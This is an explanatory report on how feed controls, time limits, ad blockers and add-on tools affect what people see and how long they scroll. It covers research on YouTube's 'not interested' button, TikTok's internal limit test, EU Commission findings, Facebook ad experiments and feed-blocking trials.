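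### How watching outweighs a tap

Suppose an app predicts how many seconds Ruth will watch each video, then scores the video by subtracting 300 times the chance that she will tap "not interested" from that number. The figure of 300 is invented for this example.

| | Expected seconds | Chance of "not interested" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diet video, before she taps | 25 | 1% | 22 |
| Diet video, after she taps | 25 | 3% | 16 |
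| Gardening video | 15 | 1% | 12 |

Her tap triples the predicted chance that she will dismiss the next diet video, but that video still ranks above the gardening video. The estimate would have to pass about 4.3% for the gardening video to rank higher. If she then watches five more diet videos to the end, the estimate may fall back towards 1%, leaving the tap with almost no effect.

The "not interested" button would have more effect if each tap carried a larger penalty. X, for example, gives it a large negative weight. But the system has far more evidence from watching than from tapping. If Ruth watches 200 videos in an evening and taps the button twice, it records a hundred views for every tap. A tap is also ambiguous, because she may be tired of diet videos, dislike the presenter or have seen that video already.

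### Two tests of YouTube's buttons

The largest independent test of these buttons is *Does This Button Work?*, a 2022 study by Becca Ricks and Jesse McCrosky of the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. Because of its date, it describes an older YouTube. The study's 22,722 volunteers had installed a browser extension that added a "stop recommending" button to YouTube. When a volunteer clicked the button, the extension sent YouTube one type of feedback, or none if the volunteer was in the comparison group. The researchers then checked how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones.

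| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

People whose extension sent "not interested" would still have got about 89 unwanted recommendations for every 100 in the comparison group. The channel control worked best, as we might expect of a filter. YouTube replied that its controls deliberately don't block whole topics or viewpoints, because that could create echo chambers. Avoiding echo chambers is a reasonable aim, but someone who taps "not interested" on a third video about the same war may well think she is asking YouTube to stop recommending videos about it.

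A year later, Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick got a very different result in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023). Their automated accounts first watched many videos on one topic, which filled the home page with more of them. Each account then repeatedly used one method of removing them. "Not interested" worked best, removing an average of 88% of the topic's recommendations from the home page.

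The two studies measured different things, but much of the gap probably comes from how the button was used. The automated accounts pressed it persistently and had stopped seeking out the topic. Mozilla's volunteers kept using YouTube as they normally would, and presumably some of them kept watching the kind of video they had rejected. So the button may work well for people who use it persistently and stop seeking out what they have rejected. In a survey of 300 American adults for the later study, 44% didn't know that the button existed.

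More recent tests have looked mainly at other platforms. In *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), the former Meta engineer Arturo Béjar and several research and campaign groups tested 47 of Instagram's safety tools for teenagers. They judged that eight worked as described, nine worked with limitations, and 30 were ineffective or no longer available. Meta called the report misleading. Many of the tools deal with messages from strangers or with searches, so the results are better evidence of how well Meta maintains its safety tools than of whether choosing "not interested" changes a feed.

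### Feeling in control

Fabbri and colleagues built a short-video site to study what people do with much finer controls. Users could set sliders for topics and for variety, and type in how many videos each of two algorithms should supply. The researchers counted how often people used each control, and asked how much control they felt they had and how well they understood the recommendations. A later version put the controls for content and for the algorithm's logic on separate pages.

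Studies like this can help designers find controls that people understand and are willing to use. They can't show that a commercial platform's controls work, because the researchers designed their system to follow users' instructions and had no advertising to sell.

Users' sense of control is also weak evidence that a platform's controls work. In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues gave people settings for a social media feed, some of which worked and some of which acted at random. People were more satisfied with their feeds when they had settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't do what they expected, they often blamed themselves. A control that does nothing could therefore still score well in a satisfaction survey.

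### Telling the feed what to show

Since 2025, several companies have let users make requests in ordinary language. Instagram's "Your Algorithm", which Meta launched for Reels in December 2025, lists a user's predicted interests and lets them type in other topics they want to see more or less of. On Threads, Meta's app for short text posts, users can publish a post that begins "Dear Algo" and says what they want, and their feed adjusts for three days. YouTube also lets users create custom feeds by typing a description.

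A language model can turn such a request into a list of topics, which the system then uses to find different candidates or change how it scores them. This partly solves the ambiguity problem, because Ruth can say that she is tired of diets but still likes recipes, which she couldn't make clear by repeatedly tapping "not interested".

A user's request may still have to compete with her behaviour. If she asks for fewer diet videos but watches every one that slips through, the company has to decide which to give more weight. If the request expires after three days, the feed goes back to following her behaviour on the fourth. Some requests also need more than a change of subject. "Show me things I'll be glad I watched" requires the platform to rank videos by a different goal, and "stop at eleven" requires it to end the feed.

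Nobody appears to have published an independent audit of these controls on a live platform yet. Researchers built the interview-based feeds described earlier, so those feeds are evidence that asking people can help, but not that Meta or YouTube does what people ask. An audit would be fairly simple. Researchers could give pairs of automated accounts the same viewing history, have one of each pair ask for fewer diet videos, and let both keep watching any that appeared. If the two feeds looked alike after a fortnight, the request would have had little effect.

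### A daily limit that saved a minute and a half

The clearest figures on a time control come from TikTok's internal documents. The state of Kentucky quoted these documents in a lawsuit against the company, and the figures became public in October 2024, when journalists obtained the redacted passages.

By default, TikTok prompted teenagers after 60 minutes of use in a day. KEYT reported that they had to enter a passcode to continue, which required a deliberate decision. In TikTok's own test, average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024). That is a reduction of 1.4%. If the limit had stopped everyone at an hour, the average would have fallen to 60 minutes or less.

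According to the complaint described in ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, TikTok judged the prompt by three measures, and reducing teenagers' screen time wasn't one of them. The first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". The complaint also alleges that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if the prompt cut teenagers' use by more than 10%, or about 11 minutes a day.

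One side chose these extracts from the documents, and TikTok said the complaint quoted them selectively and out of context. The two averages are harder to dismiss than a stray remark by an employee, but the news reports don't say how many teenagers were in the test or how long it ran.

Time limits can still work. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people who could set their own limits used their chosen apps for 22 fewer minutes a day. Those people were adults who had decided how much use was enough, and the researchers who supplied the tool had no financial stake in how long they used the apps. Most of the teenagers on TikTok had not asked for a limit, and they could get past it in a few seconds by typing a passcode.

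TikTok still doesn't publish the figure that would show whether its controls work. According to Isola's *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026), the company's 2025 risk report to EU regulators measures user tools by how many people adopt them rather than by their effect. By that measure, a time limit would look successful even if a million people set one and dismissed it every night.

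### Three findings by the European Commission

In 2026, the European Commission examined these controls while enforcing the DSA. The law requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their designs and to reduce them with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. A tool that hardly anyone benefits from may therefore not meet this requirement.

The European Commission issued the first finding, on TikTok's addictive design, on 6 February. It said that TikTok's time tools didn't seem to help people control their use, because they were easy to dismiss and added little friction, and that parental controls took time and skill to set up. The Commission wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender system. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge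 them by every available means, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*.

On 10 July, the European Commission reached much the same view of Facebook and Instagram. Even the time tools that Meta switches on by default for teenagers were easy to dismiss and didn't meaningfully reduce use, according to *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). Tips and links in a separate "safety centre" didn't seem to do enough either. The Commission asked Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks, and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented". In a statement relayed by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026), Meta disagreed and said the findings didn't take proper account of what it had done to protect teenagers.

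The November finding concerns the ranking itself. On 6 November, the Commission said that TikTok had failed to deal with "rabbit holes", meaning long runs of similar videos about subjects such as sadness or body image. Officials chose to study videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules because they were concerned about harm from repetition. They analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, according to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026). They concluded that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while.

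The Commission's reason was that TikTok's algorithm, as in the diet example, gives viewing time and interactions more weight than a user's request to see less of something (Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch*, 2026). It wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they want, stop using viewing time to choose videos, make its controls easier to find, and test the algorithm regularly. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" (Chan, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, 2026).

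If TikTok stopped using viewing time to choose recommendations, it would no longer take watching a video in horror as a sign that someone wants more. This wouldn't prevent every rabbit hole, because people also like, share and save videos without wanting more of them, as the Zentrum, a German digital rights group, points out. A teenager who really does like every video about extreme dieting would also keep getting them, unless TikTok limited repetition in some other way.

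TikTok says it limits repetition with models that spread similar videos out. But it doesn't say in its risk report how much repetition it allows, and it supports its rating of the remaining risk partly with figures on videos it has removed. Isola points out that those figures are irrelevant, because the models deal with videos that TikTok leaves up. TikTok probably has better evidence. According to a Bloomberg report that Martin cites, it made changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, but withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. American senators have demanded answers because the group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022. We can't know from his death what the changes would have done for him, but comparing the control group with other users could show how much the changes reduced repetition.

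The Commission's evidence is hard to check too. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, and its announcements omit how many taps on "not interested" it tried and how soon the effect wore off. In March, Verfassungsblog (2026) noted that the full February findings were still unpublished. The same site's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) called the legal basis of the Meta finding contestable. Still, the Commission's account of "not interested" is consistent with both YouTube studies, and its account of TikTok's time tools is consistent with TikTok's own test.

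All three findings are preliminary, so they don't yet require either company to change anything. Each company can inspect the Commission's evidence and reply before a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. For ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, the maximum would be about $11 billion if its 2025 revenue reached the $186 billion it reportedly hoped for. The Commission is still investigating rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram. It has also proposed a law, the KIDS Act, that would forbid platforms from relying only on engagement signals when recommending content to children.

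### A verdict in Los Angeles

American courts have considered the same designs under negligence law, which requires companies to take reasonable care. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who had used both services since childhood and said their design had harmed her mental health. The jury awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for the larger share. TikTok and Snap, the company behind Snapchat, had settled before the trial. Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, disagreed with the verdict, and Google said it planned to appeal.

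The jury was deciding one person's case, with evidence about her family and health as well as the apps, so its verdict doesn't show how well break reminders work for other people. The verdict matters more because it may affect the companies' decisions. The sum is trivial for firms of this size, but thousands of similar claims are pending, and a jury could think badly of a company that offered a time limit it knew was useless.

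### When a company gains from a control that works

Without that kind of pressure, a company has little reason to make a time limit effective. The app in the earlier example has a million users and earns $100,000 a day from advertising. A limit that cut average use by 10% would cost the company $10,000 a day, unless it also attracted or kept about 11% more users (1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11). A limit that people dismiss costs almost nothing, and the company can still mention it to parents and regulators.

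Companies have more incentive to offer effective controls over what appears than effective daily limits. If Ruth is bored by golf and the app stops showing it to her, she may stay longer. When Meta used predicted survey answers to rank Reels, people reported better matches and engagement rose too. X has repeatedly strengthened its penalty for "not interested" since August, perhaps for similar reasons. We should therefore expect companies to be fairly good at removing videos that people dislike and skip. But Ruth most needs the "not interested" button for videos that she watches and wishes she didn't. Removing those would reduce her viewing time, just as an effective daily limit would, so companies have less incentive to do it well.

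Companies can build firmer controls. In 2021, ByteDance limited registered users under 14 on Douyin, its Chinese version of TikTok, to 40 minutes a day and shut them out overnight, while the Chinese government was putting heavy pressure on technology companies to restrict children's use. In January 2026, YouTube announced that parents who supervise a teenager's account would be able to limit time on Shorts, and eventually to set that limit to zero. A teenager can still switch to longer videos or another account, so neither control guarantees less screen time. But users can't simply dismiss these limits, as they can TikTok's 60-minute prompt.

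## Do ad blockers protect people from this persuasion?

Companies gain little from a control that shortens visits, so some users install software that the platform didn't make. The best-known example is the ad blocker, which stops ads from loading or hides them afterwards. It protects Ruth fairly well from advertisers, but it doesn't change the ranking that keeps her watching, and it may even lead her to watch slightly more.

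### What a blocker removes

To load a web page, a browser sends dozens of requests for its parts, such as text, pictures, video and code from other companies. An ad blocker is usually a browser extension, a small program that adds features to a browser. It checks each request against filter lists, which are lists of rules about what to block. If a rule links the requested address to advertising or tracking, the blocker cancels the request, so the ad or tracker never loads.

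Some advertisements come from the same address as the rest of the page, so the blocker can't stop them from loading without breaking the page. Other rules in the lists make the browser hide any box that the page's code marks as sponsored, so the advertisement still loads but Ruth doesn't see it.

On a typical video page, the result looks like this:

| On the page | With an ad blocker |
|---|---|
| Advertisement before the video | Usually gone |
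| Sponsored items among the suggestions | Usually hidden |
| Tracking code from outside companies | Mostly blocked |
| The presenter's own plug for a sponsor | Still there, because it is part of the video |
| Ranked suggestions | Still there, in the same order |
| Autoplay | Still on |
| The platform's record of what Ruth watches | Still growing |

A blocker can do little about the last row. The platform has to send Ruth the video, so it knows what she asked for and roughly how much of it she played. Its recommender system learns from that record even if she sees no advertisements.

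A blocker reduces what the platform learns about Ruth on other sites. Many online shops include Meta code that sends Meta a record of who looked at which product, and filter lists usually block it. But a shop can send the same information from its own servers to Meta's, and no extension in Ruth's browser can prevent that.

### Why phones are harder

Extensions work in browsers because browsers let them inspect requests and change pages. Phones keep apps separate, so a blocker can't hide a box inside the TikTok app.

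Some people instead block advertisements at the network level, by setting their phone or home router not to look up the addresses of known advertising companies. This works on many games and news apps, which get their advertisements from outside companies. It mostly fails on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, which send advertisements from their own servers. The blocker can detect that the app is contacting Instagram, but encryption hides whether the app is loading a friend's photograph or an advertisement. Ruth could open Instagram in her phone's browser and use a blocker there, though the browser version is clumsier.

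Fewer people block advertisements on phones than on computers. A 2017 Reuters Institute survey of more than 70,000 online news readers in 36 countries found that 21% used a blocker on a computer and 7% on a smartphone. Those figures are old, but the technical obstacle remains, and people do much of their scrolling in apps.

### Chrome changes the rules

An extension can do only what the browser allows, and Google, which makes Chrome, earns most of its money from advertising. Under Chrome's old extension system, Manifest V2, a blocker could examine each request as it happened and decide what to do with it. Under the new one, Manifest V3, the blocker gives Chrome a set of rules in advance and Chrome does the blocking. Chrome also limits the number of rules. *Privacy vs. Profit* (2025), a study from Goethe University Frankfurt, gives the limits as 30,000 per extension and 330,000 across all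 extensions in a browser.

Google said the change would make extensions safer and faster. The safety argument has some force, because an extension that can read every request can also steal data, and some had done so. Makers of ad blockers feared that the change would make their products much less effective.

So far, the new versions of ad blockers seem to work about as well as the old ones on ordinary websites. In November 2024, the Frankfurt researchers ran the old and new versions of four popular blockers on 114 sites that carry advertising, and repeated the test ten times. The average number of ads blocked per site differed by 0.04 between the old and new versions, which chance could easily explain. The new versions also blocked trackers about as well as the old ones, and the new version of Stands blocked six more per site than the old one.

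Ruth's choice of blocker would matter more than the change of system. Both versions of uBlock blocked a median of about 34 trackers per site, while both versions of Adblock Plus blocked 17 or 18.

The limit on rules may also matter less than it sounds. *Agentic AI* (2026) describes an analysis of EasyList, one of the main filter lists, in which about 90% of the blocking rules went unused in typical browsing. A blocker could drop many of them without Ruth noticing, if its makers correctly predicted which ones she would never need.

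But the Frankfurt researchers left out sites that try to stop people using blockers. A blocker has to adapt quickly whenever such a site changes its methods, so the old system's flexibility would probably help most there. People who want the old kind of blocker now have to switch browsers, as *Agentic AI* notes. Firefox has said it will keep supporting both kinds.

### YouTube fights back

A website can detect a blocker by including a harmless item that looks like an advertisement and checking whether it loads. If it doesn't, something has probably blocked it. In 2023, YouTube began warning people with blockers that they were breaking its terms of service and might be cut off after three videos unless they allowed advertisements or paid for YouTube Premium. Blocker developers responded with rules to defeat the detection, YouTube changed its code, and both have kept making such changes since.

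In June 2024, YouTube began testing a method that is harder to block. Normally, the video player requests the advertisement separately, so a blocker can cancel that request and let the video through. The new method joins the advertisement to the video on YouTube's servers and sends both as one stream. Blocking the stream would also block the video, so a blocker would have to work out where the advertisement starts and ends, then skip it. The player often needs this information too, for example to show a "skip" button at the right moment, so a blocker may be able to find it, though this is still much more work than cancelling a request.

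YouTube can change its methods at any time, so a blocker that works this week may fail next week. Ruth would then have to update it, switch to another, watch the ads or pay.

### Do people buy less, or buy better?

In *The Impact of Ad-Blockers on Online Consumer Behavior*, Todri (2022) tracked consumers' online behaviour and found that they spent less after they began using ad blockers. The average fall was 1.45%, according to Emory University's *Ad-blockers Shave $14.2 Billion Off Consumer Spending, Says New Research*. Someone who spends $200 a month online would save $2.90. People spent less on brands they hadn't bought before, and some of that spending moved to brands they already knew. They also searched less. Nobody assigned the blockers at random, so something else that changed when people installed one could explain part of the difference.

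Lin, Cheyre and Acquisti (2024) ran a randomised experiment for *The Welfare Effects of Ad-Blocking*. They recruited American adults online and asked how much they would want to be paid to remove their ad blocker for four weeks, or to install one if they didn't have one. The median answer was $20 in both groups. Among people who had asked for less than about $20, the researchers paid a randomly chosen half to switch and told the other half to carry on as before.

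People who installed a blocker became less likely to regret their recent purchases, while people who removed theirs were less satisfied with what they had bought and with browsing in general. Slides from the same project, *The Welfare Effects of Advertising Exposure*, report no change in overall spending. Only 370 people completed the final survey, far too few to detect a fall of 1.45%, so this doesn't contradict Todri.

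The result on regret favours blockers, but the evidence for it is shaky. Among people asked to install a blocker, 71% completed the final survey, compared with 92% of those who carried on without one. Some dropped out because they didn't want a blocker, so those who remained may have been unusually keen on blockers. Participants also knew whether they had a blocker, which could have influenced their answers.

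In *The Impact of Ad-Blockers on Consumer Behavior*, Frik, Haviland and Acquisti (2019) found no such benefit when 212 people shopped for products in a laboratory with or without advertisements. Blocking had no significant effect on the prices they paid, how long they searched or how satisfied they were. The advertisements were matched to the search, not the person, so the experiment provides little evidence about advertisements that follow Ruth from site to site.

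It is also unclear whether advertisements help people find what they want or just distract them. Acquisti, Cheyre and Firullo (2026), in *Advertising and the Cost of Search*, have registered a plan to test this with data from a randomised experiment. If advertisements help, people who see them should reach their goals in fewer steps.

Ad blockers have a clearer benefit against fraud. In December 2022, the FBI advised Americans to use one when searching the internet, because criminals were buying search advertisements that imitated real companies.

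### Nine years without advertisements

If advertisements made Facebook much worse, people who don't see them should value it more than people who do. Facebook has been able to test this since 2013, because it keeps advertisements out of the main feeds of a random 0.5% of its users. The software assigns each user to a group when they join, and they stay in it permanently.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, surveyed 53,083 people from both groups in 13 countries in the spring of 2022. They offered each person between $5 and $100 to give up Facebook for a month, and told them that some of those who accepted would really be paid. They estimated that it would take $31.95 for half of the people without advertisements to accept, and $31.04 for half of those with them.

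The difference of 91 cents could easily be due to chance. With so many participants, the survey would probably have detected a true difference of more than $3.18, or about 10%. So either Facebook ads bother people only slightly, or the annoyance is offset by benefits such as finding products they like.

Four of the seven researchers worked for Meta, and a fifth had done so during the research, but the random assignment and the size of the survey make the result hard to dismiss. The survey measured how much people value Facebook, but not whether advertisements led them to waste money elsewhere. The result also applies only to one person losing advertisements while everyone else keeps them. If Facebook removed them for everybody, it would have to replace the lost revenue.

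In the same experiment, people with advertisements spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than people without them, so removing advertisements raised use by about 10% (1 ÷ 0.906 ≈ 1.10).

### Fewer advertisements, slightly more scrolling

That experiment took place inside Facebook. *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026), a University of Warwick working paper, came closer to testing what happens when someone installs an ad blocker. Between June and December 2024, the researchers recruited 1,810 Americans who used Facebook mainly in Chrome on a computer. They recruited through ads on Facebook, which ruled out anyone already blocking those ads, and described the project only as research on social media.

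All participants installed an extension that only recorded their activity for the first six weeks. It then hid most advertisements for 413 people, while 414 others kept their usual feed. The main test lasted six weeks, and the extension kept hiding advertisements for about 13 weeks after that.

Before the extension began blocking ads, about one item in eight on Facebook was an advertisement. The extension cut that share by 82%. People then saw 9% more posts and comments and spent 6% more time on Facebook. That increase was only 0.65 minutes a day, because they had been using Facebook on their computers for about 11 minutes a day.

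The 6% is uncertain. In the analysis the researchers had committed to in advance, the increase in time was not statistically significant. A few very heavy users made the averages erratic, and two other analyses that reduced their influence found clear increases. The direction also matches the 10% from Facebook's own experiment and the 7% the judge cited in Meta's monopoly case. It seems safe to say that hiding advertisements on Facebook doesn't reduce scrolling and probably increases it a little.

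Economists summarise this kind of response with an elasticity:

elasticity = percentage change in time ÷ percentage change in advertisements = 6 ÷ (−82) ≈ −0.07

A 10% cut in advertisements would raise time on Facebook by about 0.7%. Most people tolerate advertisements and keep using the platform almost as much, which helps explain why platforms show so many.

### Why interruptions hold people back

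An ad blocker may lead people to view more posts, because they have to get through fewer advertisements to see each one. It also removes one reason they leave, since clicking an advertisement can take them to a shop. In the Warwick experiment, hiding advertisements cut clicks on them by 58%.

An advertisement can also act as a stopping cue. Suppose Ruth has a 2% chance of leaving after any video and sees an advertisement after every eighth. If each advertisement adds a further 1% chance of leaving, she watches about 47 videos in an average visit. Without advertisements, she watches 50, or 6% more. These chances are invented, but they show how a very weak cue could produce an effect of the size the experiments found.

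The effect may be larger where people can't scroll past the advertisements. Ali Goli and three colleagues (2024) analysed an experiment in which the internet radio service Pandora gave almost 35 million listeners different numbers of audio advertisements for 21 months. People who got more advertisements listened less, and the effect was about three times as large as a month-long test would have shown. An advertisement before a YouTube video is more like one on the radio than one in Facebook's feed, so blocking it could increase viewing by more than 6%, though nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment on YouTube.

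Watching more isn't necessarily bad for Ruth. If she spends the same half-hour on her feed and sees posts instead of advertisements, she gets more of what she came for. But if someone installs a blocker to spend less time on an app, it seems to slightly increase that time instead.

### Worse advertisements, less scrolling

The Warwick experiment also tested the effect of making advertisements less relevant to the person seeing them. For another 538 people, the extension replaced many of Facebook's advertisements with ones that Facebook had chosen for somebody else. For a comparison group of 445, the extension used the same process but replaced each advertisement with itself.

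People clicked on the mismatched advertisements less, but for six weeks they used Facebook about as much as before. Over the whole 19 weeks, their time on it fell by 13%, or 1.7 minutes a day. The number of posts they saw also fell by 13%, and the decline came mainly from heavy users.

Badly matched advertisements seem to have reduced use more than hiding advertisements increased it. Both results make sense if a well-chosen advertisement is only a minor nuisance and an irrelevant one makes the whole feed feel worse. The delay fits this explanation, since people would need time to notice that their feed had become duller. By the end, up to half the participants had dropped out, at similar rates in every group, so the 13% result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

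If it holds up, someone who wants to scroll less might do better to turn off personalised advertising than to block advertisements. However, the experiment didn't test that setting. A platform without Ruth's data would probably show her advertisements with broad appeal rather than ones picked for a stranger.

Neither change affected how much money people wanted to give up Facebook for four weeks. This estimate is less precise than the one by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Also, the extension changed Facebook only on computers, while the question covered Facebook as a whole.

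### What if everyone blocked advertisements?

One argument for ad blockers is that if enough people used them, platforms would have less reason to maximise engagement. An extra hour of watching by someone with a blocker brings in no advertising money.

The argument works only if the platform doesn't adjust. In the earlier example of an app with a million users, six more minutes each per day brought in another $20,000. If a fifth of the users block advertisements, the same six minutes bring in only $16,000. But the company could show everyone else 25 advertisements an hour instead of 20. Its revenue would return to $100,000 a day, and the extra six minutes would again be worth $20,000. The company would have as strong a motive as before to keep people watching, and users without blockers would see more advertisements to make up for the blocked ones.

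The Warwick results suggest that a company could do this without losing much of its users' time. With an elasticity of −0.07, showing people 25% more advertisements would cut their time on the app by less than 2%. Facebook already appears to vary how many advertisements it shows different users. Advertisements made up a smaller share of the feed, by nearly two percentage points, for users whom the researchers predicted to be more sensitive to them.

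If blocking became so common that this no longer worked, platforms might rely more on subscriptions, which would weaken their motive to keep people watching. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues simulated a version of Facebook where users could pay to remove advertisements, and about 17% did. When Meta made a similar offer in Europe, fewer than 0.01% paid. So the simulation may greatly overstate how many people would pay, and a platform facing widespread blocking would probably try harder to defeat the blockers first.

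Blocking also does the most damage to businesses with less power than the platforms. Ads on a newspaper's website are easy to block because people read the site in a browser and the ads come from outside companies, whereas ads in Instagram's app are hard to block. Benjamin Shiller and colleagues (2018) found that websites with more ad-blocking visitors lost traffic over three years, apparently because they had less money to invest in content. If so, readers without blockers also got a worse site. A newspaper weakened this way may depend even more on Facebook and Google for readers.

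This makes ad blocking a poor way to put pressure on the companies that run engagement-maximising feeds. Ruth still isn't obliged to look at advertisements. People have always left the room during commercial breaks, and a newspaper can ask her to subscribe or switch off her blocker.

### A German publisher goes to court

Axel Springer, which publishes the newspapers *Bild* and *Die Welt*, has spent years trying to get German courts to stop Adblock Plus. Eyeo, which makes the blocker, lets through ads it considers unobtrusive unless the user objects, and charges large companies for this. Axel Springer first argued that Eyeo's business model was unfair competition. Germany's Federal Court of Justice disagreed in 2018, partly because users decide for themselves whether to install a blocker and publishers can deny access to those who do.

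Axel Springer also sued under copyright law. It argues that the code of a web page is a computer program, and that Adblock Plus unlawfully alters this program when it changes how the browser builds the page. Courts in Hamburg rejected the argument in 2022 and 2023. On 31 July 2025, the Federal Court of Justice set aside part of the second judgment and sent the case back to Hamburg, without ruling that ad blockers break the law. The court said the Hamburg judges hadn't looked closely enough at what the browser produces from the page's code, whether copyright protects it, and whether the blocker changes it.

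A final ruling in Axel Springer's favour could also affect extensions that hide recommendations. These change pages in much the same way as ad blockers, so a platform might use the same argument against them.

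## Which other tools reduce unwanted use?

Ad blockers don't remove Ruth's recommendations. She could also install a tool that makes an app slower to open, hides its feed, reorders its posts or locks it after an hour. Or she could leave the service for a while. In trials, some of these tools cut use by more than half. But people found the strictest ones the most annoying, and most trials lasted only a few weeks.

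### A pause before the app opens

People often open apps out of habit. Frederik Riedel, an app developer, built the app one sec to curb his own use of Instagram, according to TIME. When a user taps an app they have chosen to restrict, one sec prompts them to take a deep breath, makes them wait a few seconds, and then lets them choose whether to open it.

*Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen, 2023) followed 280 users for six weeks. On average, they abandoned 36% of their attempts to open their target apps. By the end, they also tried to open those apps 37% less often than in the first week. Together, these changes reduced the number of times they opened the apps by 57%. Someone who started by tapping an app's icon 20 times a day would end up opening it about nine times. Participants also said they spent less time on the apps and were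 more satisfied with how they used them.

These figures probably overstate the tool's effect. The study had no comparison group, and people tend to install something like this when their use is at its worst, so their use might have fallen anyway. One sec says on its research page that it gets data only from users who opt in to a study and fill out surveys at the beginning and end, so anyone who deleted the tool after three days is missing. Riedel, who sells the tool, was also one of the researchers. Fewer openings also don't necessarily mean less time, since Ruth could open an app once and stay for two hours.

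Grüning and colleagues tested which parts of the pause mattered in a separate online experiment with 500 people. The option to turn back had the strongest effect and the wait also helped, but the message asking people to reflect did not. So the tool seems to work more by giving people an easy moment to leave, like the stopping cues that autoplay removes, than by changing their minds.

### Hiding the feed

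A feed blocker hides recommendations but leaves search and content the user has chosen available. On a computer, it is usually a browser extension that finds the feed in the page's code and hides it, as an ad blocker does with ads. Ruth can still search for "dripping tap", but she no longer sees twenty other videos first.

Lyngs, Lukoff and colleagues (2020), in *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'*, tested two ways to reduce distraction on Facebook with 58 students over six weeks. During the middle weeks, some students had no newsfeed, some got reminders of what they had come to do, and a comparison group got only a white background. Both removing the feed and adding reminders helped students stay on task, and removing the feed also shortened visits. However, students often found the reminders annoying, and some of those without a feed worried about missing things. Each group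 had only about 19 students, too few to estimate the time saved reliably.

A larger trial tested a different way to empty the feed. On Facebook, Ruth can unfollow a friend, which removes the friend's posts from her feed without ending the friendship. This is tedious by hand because the average user follows more than 300 friends, pages and groups. Louis Barclay, a British developer, created an extension that sends Facebook all the unfollow requests automatically. Unfollowing changes the account, so the feed is emptier in the phone app too.

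*Starving the Newsfeed for Social Media Detox* (Purohit, Bergram and colleagues, 2023) tested Barclay's extension on American Facebook users in June 2021. Barclay was one of the researchers. After a week of normal use, the extension unfollowed everything for two groups. One group could then follow people again, while the extension immediately undid any attempt by the other group to do so. The researchers compared use in the third week with use in the first.

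| | Change in time on Facebook | Plausible range | Gave negative comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change to the feed | About zero | | 23% |
| Could follow people again | −40% | −7% to −62% | 21% |
| Could not follow people again | −64% | −44% to −77% | 56% |

Someone who had been spending 36 minutes a day on Facebook, the average in the trial, would spend about 13 minutes under the strict version. The tool worked about as well for people who described their use as compulsive as for everyone else. But one participant missed a friend's memorial service because she never saw the posts about the friend's death. Letting users follow people again seems to have prevented many of the complaints while keeping much of the reduction. Some complaints may have come from expecting a change, since a few people in the comparison group thought they were seeing fewer posts.

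Only 138 of the 327 people who enrolled supplied usable phone records. The researchers also paid participants, so the trial can't show how long people would choose to keep an empty feed without payment. Videos by strangers now fill much of the feed, and unfollowing everyone wouldn't remove them, so the effect today could be far smaller.

YouTube users can hide recommendations with browser extensions such as Unhook. The closest evidence comes from a trial of SwitchTube, a phone app for watching YouTube that Kai Lukoff and colleagues described in 2023. Users could switch between a mode that began with a search box and one that began with recommendations. Over three weeks with 46 Americans, people felt more in control and more satisfied when they could switch. Being able to switch would suit Ruth well, as she may want no suggestions while fixing a tap and plenty on a Sunday afternoon.

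### Reordering the posts

Software can also reorder the feed instead of hiding it. Researchers call such software middleware because it sits between the platform and the user. *Improving Social Media with Middleware* (Zuckerman and Brickman, 2025) uses the term for any added software that gives people more control over social media, including tools that block harassers in bulk or delete old posts.

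The best-known test of re-ranking took place on X in the summer of 2024. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X in a browser. Their extension worked in four steps:

1. It intercepted the posts that X had sent for the For You feed.
2. It passed them to the researchers' server, where software picked out the political ones.
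3. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility, such as support for political violence or opposition to working with the other party.
4. If a post showed at least four of these signs, the extension moved it far down the feed.

After three days of normal use, the extension changed the order of posts for some participants for a week, while a comparison group kept the usual order. In a parallel experiment, the extension added hostile posts instead.

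People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party about two degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100. While scrolling, they also reported feeling five points less angry and almost four points less sad, out of 100. The effect on emotions had disappeared by the post-experiment survey. Almost three-quarters of all participants hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X.

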